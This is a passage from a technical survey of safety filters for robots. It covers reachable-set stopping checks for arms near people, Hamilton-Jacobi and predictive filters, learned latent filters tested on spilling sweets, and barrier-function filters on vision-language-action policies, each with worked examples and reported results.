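The robot has a verified stop at the start, because it is at rest and only has to stay there. Suppose it also has one at the beginning of some later step. The layer adds a new stop to the end of the proposed step and checks the whole motion. If the check succeeds, the robot executes the step and keeps the new stop in reserve. If the check fails, the robot executes the first part of the old stop, and the rest of the old stop remains valid. Either way, the robot completes the step safely and has a verified stop at the beginning of the next one.

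This version of the argument requires only one safe manoeuvre from the current state, rather than a safe set, which engineers usually have to compute in advance for all states. If a camera fails or the computer doesn't finish the new check in time, the previously checked stopping manoeuvre remains valid, because the earlier check already allowed for everything the surroundings could do in the meantime.

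An intervention can be very short, because the layer keeps checking new motions while the arm brakes, and the arm speeds up again as soon as one passes. The arm brakes along its intended path, so it can continue from wherever it slowed down.

Hsu and colleagues apply the same argument to a robot in an unmapped building. Their filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop on floor it has already found to be free. New observations only add to the free floor, so they never invalidate a stop. But this works only if nothing in the building moves. Near people, the filter also has to work out where they could go before the robot stops.

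### Where the arm and the person could be

The reachable set of a person or a robot at time $t$ contains every state they could be in, given bounds on their movements and on measurement errors. Computers usually can't calculate this set exactly, so the layer uses a larger set that is certain to contain it. The layer rules out a collision by showing that the space the arm could occupy never overlaps the space the person could occupy.

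Thumm and Althoff enclose each link of the arm and each part of the body in a capsule, a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. A capsule contains all points within a fixed radius of a line segment. Two capsules are separate if the shortest distance between their line segments exceeds the sum of their radii, which a computer can check very quickly.

The person's capsules grow with time. Suppose a body part has radius $r$ and moves no faster than $v$, the sensors misjudge its position by at most $\delta$, and their measurements arrive with a delay $\tau$. After $t$ seconds, the capsule needs a radius of

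$$r(t) = r + \delta + v(\tau + t)$$

For a hand with a radius of 10 cm, a measurement error of 2 cm, a delay of 0.05 seconds and a top speed of 1.6 m/s, the region the hand could occupy has a radius of 20 cm at the start and 60 cm after 0.25 seconds. The arm's capsules only have to allow for tracking error, which is how far the motors stray from the planned path. If a link has a radius of 8 cm and a tracking error of 1 cm, its centre line must be more than 69 cm from the hand's at the end of a 0.25-second stop. The layer checks each short time interval separately, so the arm may pass through a place that the hand could reach only later.

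Frequent checks let the arm work closer to people. Thumm and Althoff's policy chose a new goal five times a second, while the safety layer ran 250 times a second and took about 0.5 milliseconds per check. They assumed that people move at up to 2 m/s. If the layer had approved each 0.2-second action as a whole, it would have needed to allow for an extra 40 cm of human movement before braking could begin. Checking every 4 milliseconds reduces that extra distance to less than 1 cm.

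They tested the layer on a simulated six-joint arm, using a recording of a person walking up to a table and working with a wrench. In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. About 20% of episodes ended in a dangerous collision without the layer, and none did with it. The arm reached the goal in about 65% of episodes in both cases. With the layer, another 10% ended when the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which the rule permits, and the remaining 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

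In the second experiment, the person stood in the arm's direct path. Without the layer, the arm hit the person in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% of episodes after that. It never learned to reach the goal. With the layer, the arm had no dangerous collisions and learned to move around the person.

All episodes used variations of one recording, and the check assumed that the arm followed its planned path exactly. The experiments therefore mainly confirm that the software works as intended. For other human movements, the guarantee depends on the proof, and therefore on the assumed top speed and the accuracy of the measurements.

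### Stopping before contact or limiting its energy

In these experiments, the arm had to be at rest before anyone could touch it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, calls this speed and separation monitoring. The alternative is power and force limiting, which lets a moving arm touch a person if the contact is too weak to cause harm. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, use both rules to check the action chunks of diffusion policies. At every moment $t$, the motion has to satisfy

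$$C_{\text{robot}}(t) \cap C_{\text{person}}(t) = \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad T_{\text{robot}}(t) \le T_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $C_{\text{robot}}$ and $C_{\text{person}}$ are the spaces that the robot and the person could occupy, $T_{\text{robot}}$ is the robot's kinetic energy, and $T_{\text{safe}}$ is the highest safe energy. For speed and separation monitoring, $T_{\text{safe}}$ is zero.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, set the energy limit according to the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the arm could clamp the person against something. In one of their tests, the arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the point of contact. For a blunt contact with a hand, the limit is 0.49 joules, so this arm could move at

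$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.49}{4.26}} \approx 0.48 \text{ m/s}$$

If the tool has a sharp edge that could clamp the hand against a table, the energy limit is 0.02 joules, so the arm may move at only 0.10 m/s. If the hand is free to move away from the same edge, the limit is 0.375 joules, which allows 0.42 m/s. A layer that can rule out clamping can therefore let the arm move about four times as fast.

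SARA shield uses reachable sets to check whether a robot arm could clamp a person's body part. The arm can clamp a body part against a fixed surface only if three conditions hold: the body part could touch both the arm and the surface, the gap between them is no wider than the body part, and some point on the arm is moving towards the surface. Similar conditions apply to clamping between two links of the arm. If the system can rule out any of these conditions, it uses the higher energy limit.

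To compare safety rules, the team recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws next to a stationary arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have moved along its path under each rule. The table shows this distance as a share of the distance the arm would have covered without a safety rule.

| Safety rule | Distance covered |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever a person is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
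| Never move faster than 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact becomes possible | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

On a real arm with people working next to it, SARA shield achieved 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment. The team also had the arm clamp a force-measuring device that imitated the stiffness of five body parts. None of 100 measurements, taken with four tool shapes, exceeded the limit that applied to it.

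The guarantee covers only the arm's energy. Thumm and colleagues assume that people don't make an impact worse by moving towards the arm, but a hand that swings into a sharp edge could be injured even if the arm is at rest. SARA shield also limits only the initial impact. If the arm keeps pressing on a clamped hand, another system has to release the hand. In the clamping tests, the arm used a force sensor to react within 0.1 seconds.

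### Considering every possible manoeuvre

A filter that considers only braking sometimes intervenes when the robot could still avoid a collision in another way. Suppose a robot approaches the edge of a pillar at 2 m/s and can accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction. It needs 1 m to stop. If moving 5 cm sideways is enough to clear the pillar, the robot can do this in 0.22 seconds, while travelling 0.45 m forward. At a distance of 0.7 m it is therefore still safe, provided the floor beyond the pillar is free, but the filter would already have intervened.

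Hamilton–Jacobi reachability takes every possible manoeuvre into account. It treats safety as a game between the robot and an opponent who controls disturbances such as gusts of wind or a slippery floor. A margin function $g(x)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, is negative in failure states. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will occur from state $x$ onwards if the robot always chooses the best action and the opponent the worst disturbance. As Hsu and colleagues describe, a program computes it backwards from the last step $H$:

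$$V_H(x) = g(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \min\Bigl\{g(x),\ \max_u \min_d V_{k+1}\bigl(f(x,u,d)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

The function $f$ gives the next state for action $u$ and disturbance $d$. The opponent chooses $d$ after the robot has chosen $u$, so the robot can't rely on a favourable $d$.

For example, a robot drives straight at a wall at distance $D$. It can brake at 2 m/s², so it loses up to 0.2 m/s in each 0.1-second step. Without disturbances, a robot at 0.2 m/s can stop in one step and covers 1 cm, so its value is $D$ minus 1 cm. At 0.4 m/s, it covers 3 cm in the first step and slows to 0.2 m/s, so its value is $D$ minus 4 cm. Each round of the calculation gives the value for a speed 0.2 m/s higher. After five rounds, the value at 1 m/s is $D$ minus 25 cm, which agrees with the stopping distance $v^2/4$. If a wet floor could reduce the braking to 1.5 m/s², the robot would need about 33 cm to stop,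 and its value at a distance of 40 cm would fall from 15 cm to about 7 cm.

Once the values stop changing, the states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest possible safe set. The filter lets a proposed action $a$ through if

$$\min_d V\bigl(f(x,a,d)\bigr) \ge 0$$

and otherwise switches to the action with the highest worst-case value. No filter with the same model and the same worst-case guarantee can intervene less.

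The switching can make the robot's motion jerky. If the policy keeps steering towards the boundary of the safe set, the filter repeatedly takes over and returns control. Hess and colleagues note that engineers often keep the fallback active for longer to prevent this, but that gives the policy less control. Where $V$ is smooth, it can also serve as a barrier function, so that the filter slows the robot gradually. Lidard and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety with Agency* that a smoother filter for assisted race driving preserved human drivers' sense of control better than a switching filter that intervenes as little as possible.

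The main obstacle is computation. The program usually stores $V$ on a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, a robot described by two variables needs 10,000 values. Six variables need $10^{12}$ values, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and would need $10^{28}$ values. According to Hsu and colleagues, six continuous variables is about the limit. The values also apply only to the failure set used to compute them, so a moving obstacle requires more variables or a new calculation. Researchers have split systems into smaller parts and trained neural networks to approximate $V$, including in learned state spaces, but a network's errors can invalidate the guarantee.

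### Searching for an escape at every step

A predictive safety filter looks for a safe manoeuvre only from the robot's current state. At each step, it solves an optimisation problem over the next $N$ commands:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \quad x_i \notin F, \quad x_N \in \Omega$$

Here $x_0$ is the current state, $F$ is the failure set and $\Omega$ is a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still. The commands must also stay within the motors' limits. Only the first command has to be close to the policy's proposal $u_{\text{prop}}$. The others form a backup plan that shows the robot can still reach $\Omega$. The robot executes the first command, and the filter then solves the problem again from the new state.

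Hess and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² and a 1.5-second plan of 30 steps. The vehicle can slow by up to 7.5 m/s during the plan. The filter therefore accepts any state where the vehicle is moving at 7.5 m/s or less and has room to stop, even though the engineers specified only standing still as safe. In this example, the vehicle behaved almost as it would with a Hamilton–Jacobi filter.

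The guarantee again follows by induction. After the robot has executed the first command, completing the rest of the plan and then standing still is a valid plan for the next step. If the solver can't find a better plan in time, the robot can continue with the old one.

Disturbances, however, can push the robot off its planned path. Tube model predictive control adds a tracking controller and computes how far the robot could stray from that path. The planned path then has to keep that much extra distance from every obstacle. If a robot 50 cm wide could stray 6 cm to either side, the filter wouldn't let it through a doorway 60 cm wide.

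Even a small disturbance outside the assumed limits can leave the optimisation problem without a solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) therefore adds a second problem that always has a solution, because it permits constraint violations but penalises them. Its solution steers the system back towards states where the original problem is solvable, but can't guarantee that no harm occurs before the recovery is complete.

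Because it plans ahead, a predictive filter can also use more of what the policy outputs. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, consider a policy that proposes several manoeuvres with different weights. They represent the proposals as a mixture of normal distributions over whole trajectories. Their filter then looks for the safe trajectory with the highest probability density:

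$$\max_{x \text{ safe}} \ \sum_m \alpha_m\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m)$$

Each proposal $m$ has a weight $\alpha_m$, an average trajectory $\mu_m$ and a spread $\Sigma_m$. If an obstacle blocks the proposal with the largest weight, the best safe trajectory may be close to a different proposal.

The new filter was tested on a simulated car that could park in any of four spaces. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the side the policy initially preferred. With a planning horizon of two seconds, a filter that followed only the highest-weighted proposal parked the car in all 50 open scenarios and in none of the 50 blocked ones. The new filter succeeded in 99 of the 100 and had no collisions. However, the solver finds only locally best trajectories, so it can miss a better route. The optimisation problem also doesn't require each plan to end at rest, because the simulated car can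 change its speed almost instantly. A real car's plans would have to end at rest, because the car could otherwise reach the end of a plan too fast to avoid a crash.

### What the filters have in common

The table compares the three approaches. All three need obstacle locations and a model with reliable limits on disturbances.

| Approach | Computation | When it intervenes unnecessarily | Other requirements |
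|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Very large before deployment, small at each step | Only when the assumed disturbances are worse than the real ones | Few state variables |
| Reachable sets with a fixed stop | Under a millisecond per check for the arms above | When the robot could escape by another manoeuvre, or the computed sets are too large | A state of rest that is safe |
| Predictive safety filter | An optimisation problem at each step, with no firm time limit for many robots | When the horizon is too short, the safety margins are too wide or the solver misses an escape | A safe set in which each plan can end |

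A fixed stop is often the most practical choice for a robot arm near people because it is fast and the arm can usually stand still safely. Some robots, such as fixed-wing drones in flight, can't stop where they are.

Hsu and colleagues prove that all these filters, and those that use barrier functions, work for the same reason. Each has a fallback and a monitor, which gives every action $u$ in state $x$ a score $\Delta(x,u)$. The score may be zero or higher only if the robot hasn't failed and the fallback can keep it safe after the action. The monitor may reject safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. The filter must also satisfy

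$$\Delta\bigl(x, u_{\text{fallback}}\bigr) \ge 0 \ \Rightarrow\ \Delta\bigl(x, u_{\text{executed}}\bigr) \ge 0$$

If the fallback passes the check, the action the robot executes must pass it too. The robot stays safe under any policy if the fallback passes in the first state.

In a Hamilton–Jacobi filter, the score is the lowest value of $V$ that could follow the action. With a barrier function, the fallback is the command that raises $h$ fastest, even though the filter may never use that command. For an arm with a fixed stop, the score is positive if the reachable sets show that the arm can still brake safely after the action.

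The theorem doesn't restrict where the fallback comes from. A more capable fallback gives the policy more freedom, because the robot can recover from more states. Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest training a neural network to find evasive manoeuvres and checking each one with reachable sets before the robot relies on it. If a manoeuvre fails the check, the robot carries out the last one that passed.

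## Safety filters learned from data

A filter that prevents collisions needs the positions of obstacles, but positions and distances are little help with many other accidents. When a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end, whether the sweets fall out depends on how the bag folds and how quickly the arm moves. The cameras can't see inside the bag, and nobody has a formula for when a spill becomes unavoidable. It is much easier to tell from a photo whether sweets have spilled onto the table, packaging has torn or a stack has toppled. Latent safety filters therefore learn what failure looks like from labelled images, and how it comes about from recordings of the robot.

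### From labelled images to a filter

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) began with a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. Its encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's position readings into a list of numbers $z$, the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state, $\hat z'$, from $z$ and an action $a$. The team then trained a classifier $\ell(z)$ to give positive scores to safe states and negative scores to failures.

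This classifier recognises a spill only after it has happened. To find out whether one is still avoidable, the team computed a reachability value function, the lowest score that will occur if the robot acts as safely as possible. On the real arm, the latent state had about 98,000 numbers, far too many for a grid. The team therefore trained a network to approximate the function, using motions that the world model predicted:

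$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(\hat z')\Bigr\}$$

The same training produces a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest value. During operation, the filter predicts the state $\hat z'$ after each proposed action and switches to the fallback if $V(\hat z')$ is at or below a small threshold $\varepsilon$.

The factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 so that the training converges, but this makes $V$ overestimate safety when a failure is far off. Suppose the classifier's score is 1 before a spill and −1 afterwards, and $\gamma$ is 0.98. If a spill in $n$ steps is unavoidable, then $V = 1 - 2 \times 0.98^n$, which is negative only up to $n = 34$. At 15 actions a second, that gives 2.3 seconds of warning. A threshold of 0.3, which the team used on the real arm, would extend the warning to 51 steps, or 3.4 seconds.

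In a simulated test with blocks, the classifier recognised a failure at step 28, after the blocks had fallen over. The value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The team also tested the method on a simulated car, for which they could calculate the exact safe set. The fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where this was possible, and a similar network with access to the car's exact position did so from 246.

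### Keeping sweets in the bag

For the hardware experiments, the team recorded 1,300 motions of an arm near an open bag of Skittles. Of these, 1,000 were random, 150 lifted the bag without spilling and 150 spilled. They labelled the images by hand. With the filter running, a human operator could move the bag from side to side by its closed end, though more slowly than intended. The filter blocked a sharp upward pull but didn't intervene when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

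The same filter then checked two diffusion policies. One was trained on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by the closed end while the opening was sealed. It spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single Skittle. The other policy was trained on safe lifts and spilled one Skittle in 15 runs, with or without the filter. These rates are rough because there were so few runs, and 4 spills in 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 8% and 55%.

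The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. But it failed to prevent spills from Classic and Peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The team suspects that the encoder encoded these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the world model's predictions didn't match how they moved.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the same switching rule to the velocity commands of a walking humanoid.

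### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A world model can also predict an escape that is physically impossible. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a danger zone that was missing from the training data. In the model's prediction, the car enters the zone and then reappears in a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions will treat the zone as harmless.

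Their filter, UNISafe, counts unfamiliar predictions as failures. It uses $K$ networks with different starting weights, each of which predicts a probability distribution $p_k$ for the next latent state. Their disagreement is

$$u = H\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Bigr) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If an outcome is random but familiar, all the networks predict the same wide distribution and $u$ is zero. If each network is confident but they predict different outcomes, $u$ is large. When $u$ exceeds a threshold, UNISafe gives the state a negative score, so the value function steers the robot away from it.

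UNISafe sets this threshold by conformal prediction on runs held out from training. As with FAIL-Detect, this limits false alarms in familiar situations but not missed dangers. In a simulated car test, the filter detected 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when the team raised it by 0.3.

In another simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. It failed in 41% of 1,000 runs without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. A version of UNISafe that didn't separate disagreement between networks from ordinary randomness failed in 18%, but 28% of its runs timed out, compared with 8% for the full version. On a real arm, the team replayed 50 motions that had knocked over a Jenga tower, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the original filter. UNISafe can't detect every bad prediction,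 because networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A filter that switches to a fallback may prevent a spill but also prevent the robot from finishing its task. If the policy keeps trying to lift the bag by the wrong end and the fallback keeps stopping it, the bag stays on the table. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, therefore built LatentCBF, which changes the proposed action as little as possible. It uses a learned value $Q(z,a)$ for taking action $a$ and acting as safely as possible afterwards, and accepts an action if

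$$Q(z,a) - \varepsilon \ge q\,\bigl(V(z) - \varepsilon\bigr), \qquad 0 \le q < 1$$

This is the discrete-time barrier condition with the value function as the barrier. On the real arm, the filter can check 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds and choose the acceptable one closest to the proposed action.

The original value function is poorly suited to this because its classifier jumps from positive to negative at the edge of the failure set. This leaves $V$ almost flat elsewhere, so cautious and reckless actions get similar values. LatentCBF adds a training penalty that makes the score change more steadily between safe and failed examples. In a simulated car task, this reduced the largest change in a single step from 1.2 to 0.17. The original training also used only the fallback's actions, which are often very different from those a task policy proposes, so LatentCBF takes half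 of its training data from a task policy.

In the first hardware test, the arm held a Skittles bag by its closed end and was commanded to lift it along a fixed diagonal path. Without a filter, the bag spilled every time. The switching filter hardly let the arm move. LatentCBF removed the upward part of the motion and let the arm slide the bag along the table. When the team left out the task policy's data, the motion became erratic and the bag spilled in 20% of trials.

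The team then filtered a diffusion policy that had learned both safe and unsafe grasps. They ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the smoothness penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All of LatentCBF's stalls came from one starting position, where its corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations that the policy hadn't learned to handle. Even with no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could be as high as about 5%.

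### Rules in ordinary language

Each of these filters guards against the failures it was trained on, so a new rule usually requires new training. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a single filter that also takes a written rule as input, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". The vision-language part of the robot policy $\pi_{0.5}$ turns the rule, the camera images and the arm's position into a latent state. The filter's value function can then give the same scene different values under different rules.

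The simulated tests used 50 scenes per task. When the arm had to move a block to a goal, it hit a forbidden object in 76% of runs without a filter, 46% with the general filter, and 56% with separate filters for each object. But the general filter also reduced the share of successful runs from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, it reduced collisions from 84% to 72% of runs, while the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%. Separate filters reduced collisions in this task further, to 58%.

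The team steered the arm towards one of two objects to test whether the filter followed the rule or avoided every object. In the block-moving task, the arm touched the object named in the rule in 26% of runs and the other object in 74%. With objects that were not in the training data, such as a moka pot, collisions with the named object doubled to 52% in this task and rose from 38% to 56% in the wiping task.

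The filter adapted better to new colours. When the arm had to pick up three blocks in a prescribed order, it grasped only correct blocks in 80% of runs with familiar colours and 82% with new ones. With four blocks, however, the rate fell from 64% with familiar colours to 44% with new ones.

### Moving the threshold during operation

A fixed threshold is unreliable when the value function makes larger errors in some situations than in others. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, developed ACoFi, which adjusts the threshold as the robot moves. After each step, ACoFi uses the new camera image to update the value of the last action and records how far the prediction exceeded the updated value. It then subtracts a high percentile of these errors from the next prediction.

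For example, ignoring the discount factor, suppose the predicted value of an action is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1. If the 80th percentile of past errors is 0.3, the corrected value is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and ACoFi allows the action. If the errors grow until that percentile reaches 0.45, the corrected value falls to 0.05 and the fallback takes over. Adaptive conformal inference sets the percentile, so the correction increases after ACoFi has underestimated the error.

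The team tested ACoFi on a simulated vehicle that had to reach goals without hitting obstacles. In runs of 1,000 steps, the learned value was in the unsafe range on 287 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed-threshold filter and 36 with ACoFi at a target error rate of 20%. The vehicle reached an average of 5.9 goals per run without a filter and 1.2 with either filter.

ACoFi guarantees that, in the long run, its correction will be too small on at most a chosen share of steps, here one in five. This is much weaker than a limit on accidents. The correction is judged against an updated value from the same learned network, and the fallback has no guarantee. The experiment also counted violations using the learned value rather than actual collisions. If the encoder leaves out an obstacle, both the prediction and the updated value can be too high, and ACoFi will detect no error.

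*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) applies the same kind of adjustment to the world model. Its filter measures the prediction error, which is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next observation. It then uses the lowest value among all states within a margin based on these errors.

### Verifying the learned function

Learned filters add more unverified networks to the robot. The encoder, world model, classifier, value function and fallback can all be wrong, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter therefore has no formal guarantee.

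Engineers can verify the learned function. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) draw $N$ random states from the set that a network classifies as safe. They simulate the learned fallback from each state and count the $k$ runs that fail. They then choose $\epsilon$ large enough that, if a share $\epsilon$ of the set were unsafe, $k$ or fewer failures would occur with probability at most $\beta$. The unsafe share is then at most $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$. For example, 3 failures in 1,000 runs give a limit of about 0.8% with 95% confidence.

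They applied this to three simulated cars that had to avoid each other, a problem with nine state variables, which is too many for a grid. Accepting some failures in the sample let them certify a set about 45% larger, while the guaranteed safe share fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%. This share applies to states drawn at random, so a policy that often drives close to the edge of the set, where errors are more likely to matter, could encounter the unsafe states much more often.

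A worst-case proof for a learned barrier function must cover every state. Suppose a network has learned $h = d - 0.2v^2$ for a robot at distance $d$ from a wall and speed $v$, with brakes that deliver 2 m/s². At 0.2 m and 1 m/s, $h$ is zero, so it must not fall. But even under full braking it falls at $1 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.2$ m/s, so a verifier would reject the function. The correct factor is 0.25. Testing a sample of states can miss such errors. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) therefore uses the same type of bounds as the policy verifier α,β-CROWN, and *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) builds on them for quadrotors. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) deals with barriers that are ReLU networks.

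All of this requires reliable equations of motion, which exist for cars and quadrotors but not for a bag of sweets. Engineers could test a latent filter against its own world model, but the M&M's experiment shows that such a test would prove little about a different bag.

### Calibrating the threshold

Engineers can calibrate a safety filter statistically, without equations of motion. They collect actions that led to failure and set the filter's threshold so that the probability of accepting another such action is at most, say, 2%. This limit applies to each hazardous action, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher.

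The 2% is also an average over all types of hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball in a maze. The walls stayed in place, but a block visible only to the camera appeared in a different position in each episode. The team calibrated filters that used three different encoders.

| Encoder | All hazards accepted | Hazards from the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
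|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's encoder, trained without safety labels | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model's encoder, trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder, trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target within statistical error, but the first missed 15% of the hazards that the block caused. Its encoder had discarded the block, even though the block was in the images. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, this filter never distinguished the safe scene from the dangerous one. A separate encoder largely solved the problem, and the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter. But the calibration data came from random actions, so the 2% limit doesn't automatically apply to a planner's actions.

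Calibration can't help if a hidden danger keeps growing, as when two pots of soup look identical on camera but one is getting hotter. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a mathematical example in which the model predicts every latent state perfectly and the filter always reports that the system is safe, while the real system becomes more and more dangerous. The paper proves that no monitor can detect this from the latent states and actions alone. If the difference between states that look the same is limited, a margin is enough. For example, if pots that look the same can differ by up to 15 °C, the filter has to keep the soup 15 °C below the maximum temperature, plus an allowance for prediction errors. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates failures on real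 hardware in which the current observation didn't reveal the critical quantity.

### Is judging easier than acting?

Another reply to the objection is that a learned filter could be more reliable than the policy it checks, because recognising a failure should be easier than performing the task. Labelling a spill in a photo is easier than lifting the bag, but violations of arbitrary rules are harder to recognise. Tabbara and colleagues gave eleven vision-language models a rule about objects to avoid and 500 images from simulated robot tasks. In half of the images, the robot had touched or disturbed one of these objects.

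The best model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the failures and 95% of the safe images. Five models recognised less than 10% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 86% of the failures but also classified 64% of the safe images as failures. The team therefore used distances from the simulator to train their own filter.

A filter also has to determine whether a failure is still avoidable, and its fallback has to be good enough to avoid it. In the block-moving task, one version of the filter received the exact positions of all objects, so it didn't have to recognise them in images. The arm still hit a forbidden object in 46% of runs, the same rate as with cameras.

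## Safety filters on vision-language-action models

Vision-language models often fail to recognise that a robot has broken a rule, but they can perform narrower tasks, such as identifying the object most likely to be in the way. Several teams have combined these models with barrier functions to filter the actions of vision-language-action models around household objects.

A typical VLA model for a robot arm outputs seven numbers per time step: three for the gripper's velocity, three for its rotation and one to open or close it. In most of the tests below, the model $\pi_{0.5}$ outputs ten such actions at once, or half a second of motion at 20 actions a second. A barrier filter can correct these commands, but it needs information that the model doesn't output: where the obstacles are and which objects the task requires the robot to touch. If the task is to pick up a bowl, for example, a filter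 that kept the gripper away from everything on the table would prevent the robot from doing it.

### From a camera image to a corrected action

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, which filters the actions of an existing VLA model without retraining it. At the start of a run, a vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and identifies the one most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton". AEGIS doesn't stop the arm from touching anything else on the table, such as a bowl.

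A detector called GroundingDINO then searches the image for the named object and draws a box around the best match. The software uses depth measurements from two cameras to convert this region into a cloud of points in space. For example, if a camera has a focal length of 500 pixels, a point 1 m away that appears 100 pixels to the right of the image centre is 20 cm to the right of the camera's axis. To remove stray measurements, the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the cloud and keeps only the largest cluster of the rest. It then computes the smallest ellipsoid that contains these points.

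A second ellipsoid, with half-axes of 6, 12 and 11 cm, represents the gripper. The barrier value $h$ is the gap between the two ellipsoids. To calculate it, AEGIS places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid, measures the distance from this plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid, and shifts the point of contact to maximize that distance. The usual quadratic program then finds the command closest to the policy's that meets the barrier condition, with $\alpha = 10$ per second.

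In the simulated tests, the gripper's velocity is 0.2 times the command. If each component of the command lies between −1 and 1, the gripper can move at up to 0.2 m/s along each axis, and the filter starts to slow a head-on approach when the gap is 2 cm. The correction takes 0.36 milliseconds, about 1/47 of the time the VLA model takes.

### Results on SafeLIBERO

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from 16 tasks in LIBERO, an existing simulated benchmark whose scenes rarely have anything in the arm's way. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. This gives 32 scenarios and, at 50 runs each, 1,600 runs. A run counts as a success if the robot completes the task, even if it hits the obstacle.

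The team ran the tests once with the gripper's rotation fixed and once with full actions. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, as a second unfiltered policy.

| Policy | Collisions avoided, no rotation | Tasks completed, no rotation | Collisions avoided, full actions | Tasks completed, full actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.1% | 22.8% | 11.3% | 26.2% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 18.7% | 50.9% | 17.1% | 57.8% |
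| $\pi_{0.5}$ with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The paper prints 5.7% instead of 11.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, but its results for the four groups of tasks average 11.3%.

Avoiding collisions also helped the robot finish its tasks, because a toppled obstacle often blocked the target, except on long tasks with full actions, where AEGIS reduced the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. On a real Franka arm, $\pi_{0.5}$ hit the obstacles in two tasks and AEGIS avoided them, but the paper gives no collision rates.

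### What the theorem leaves out

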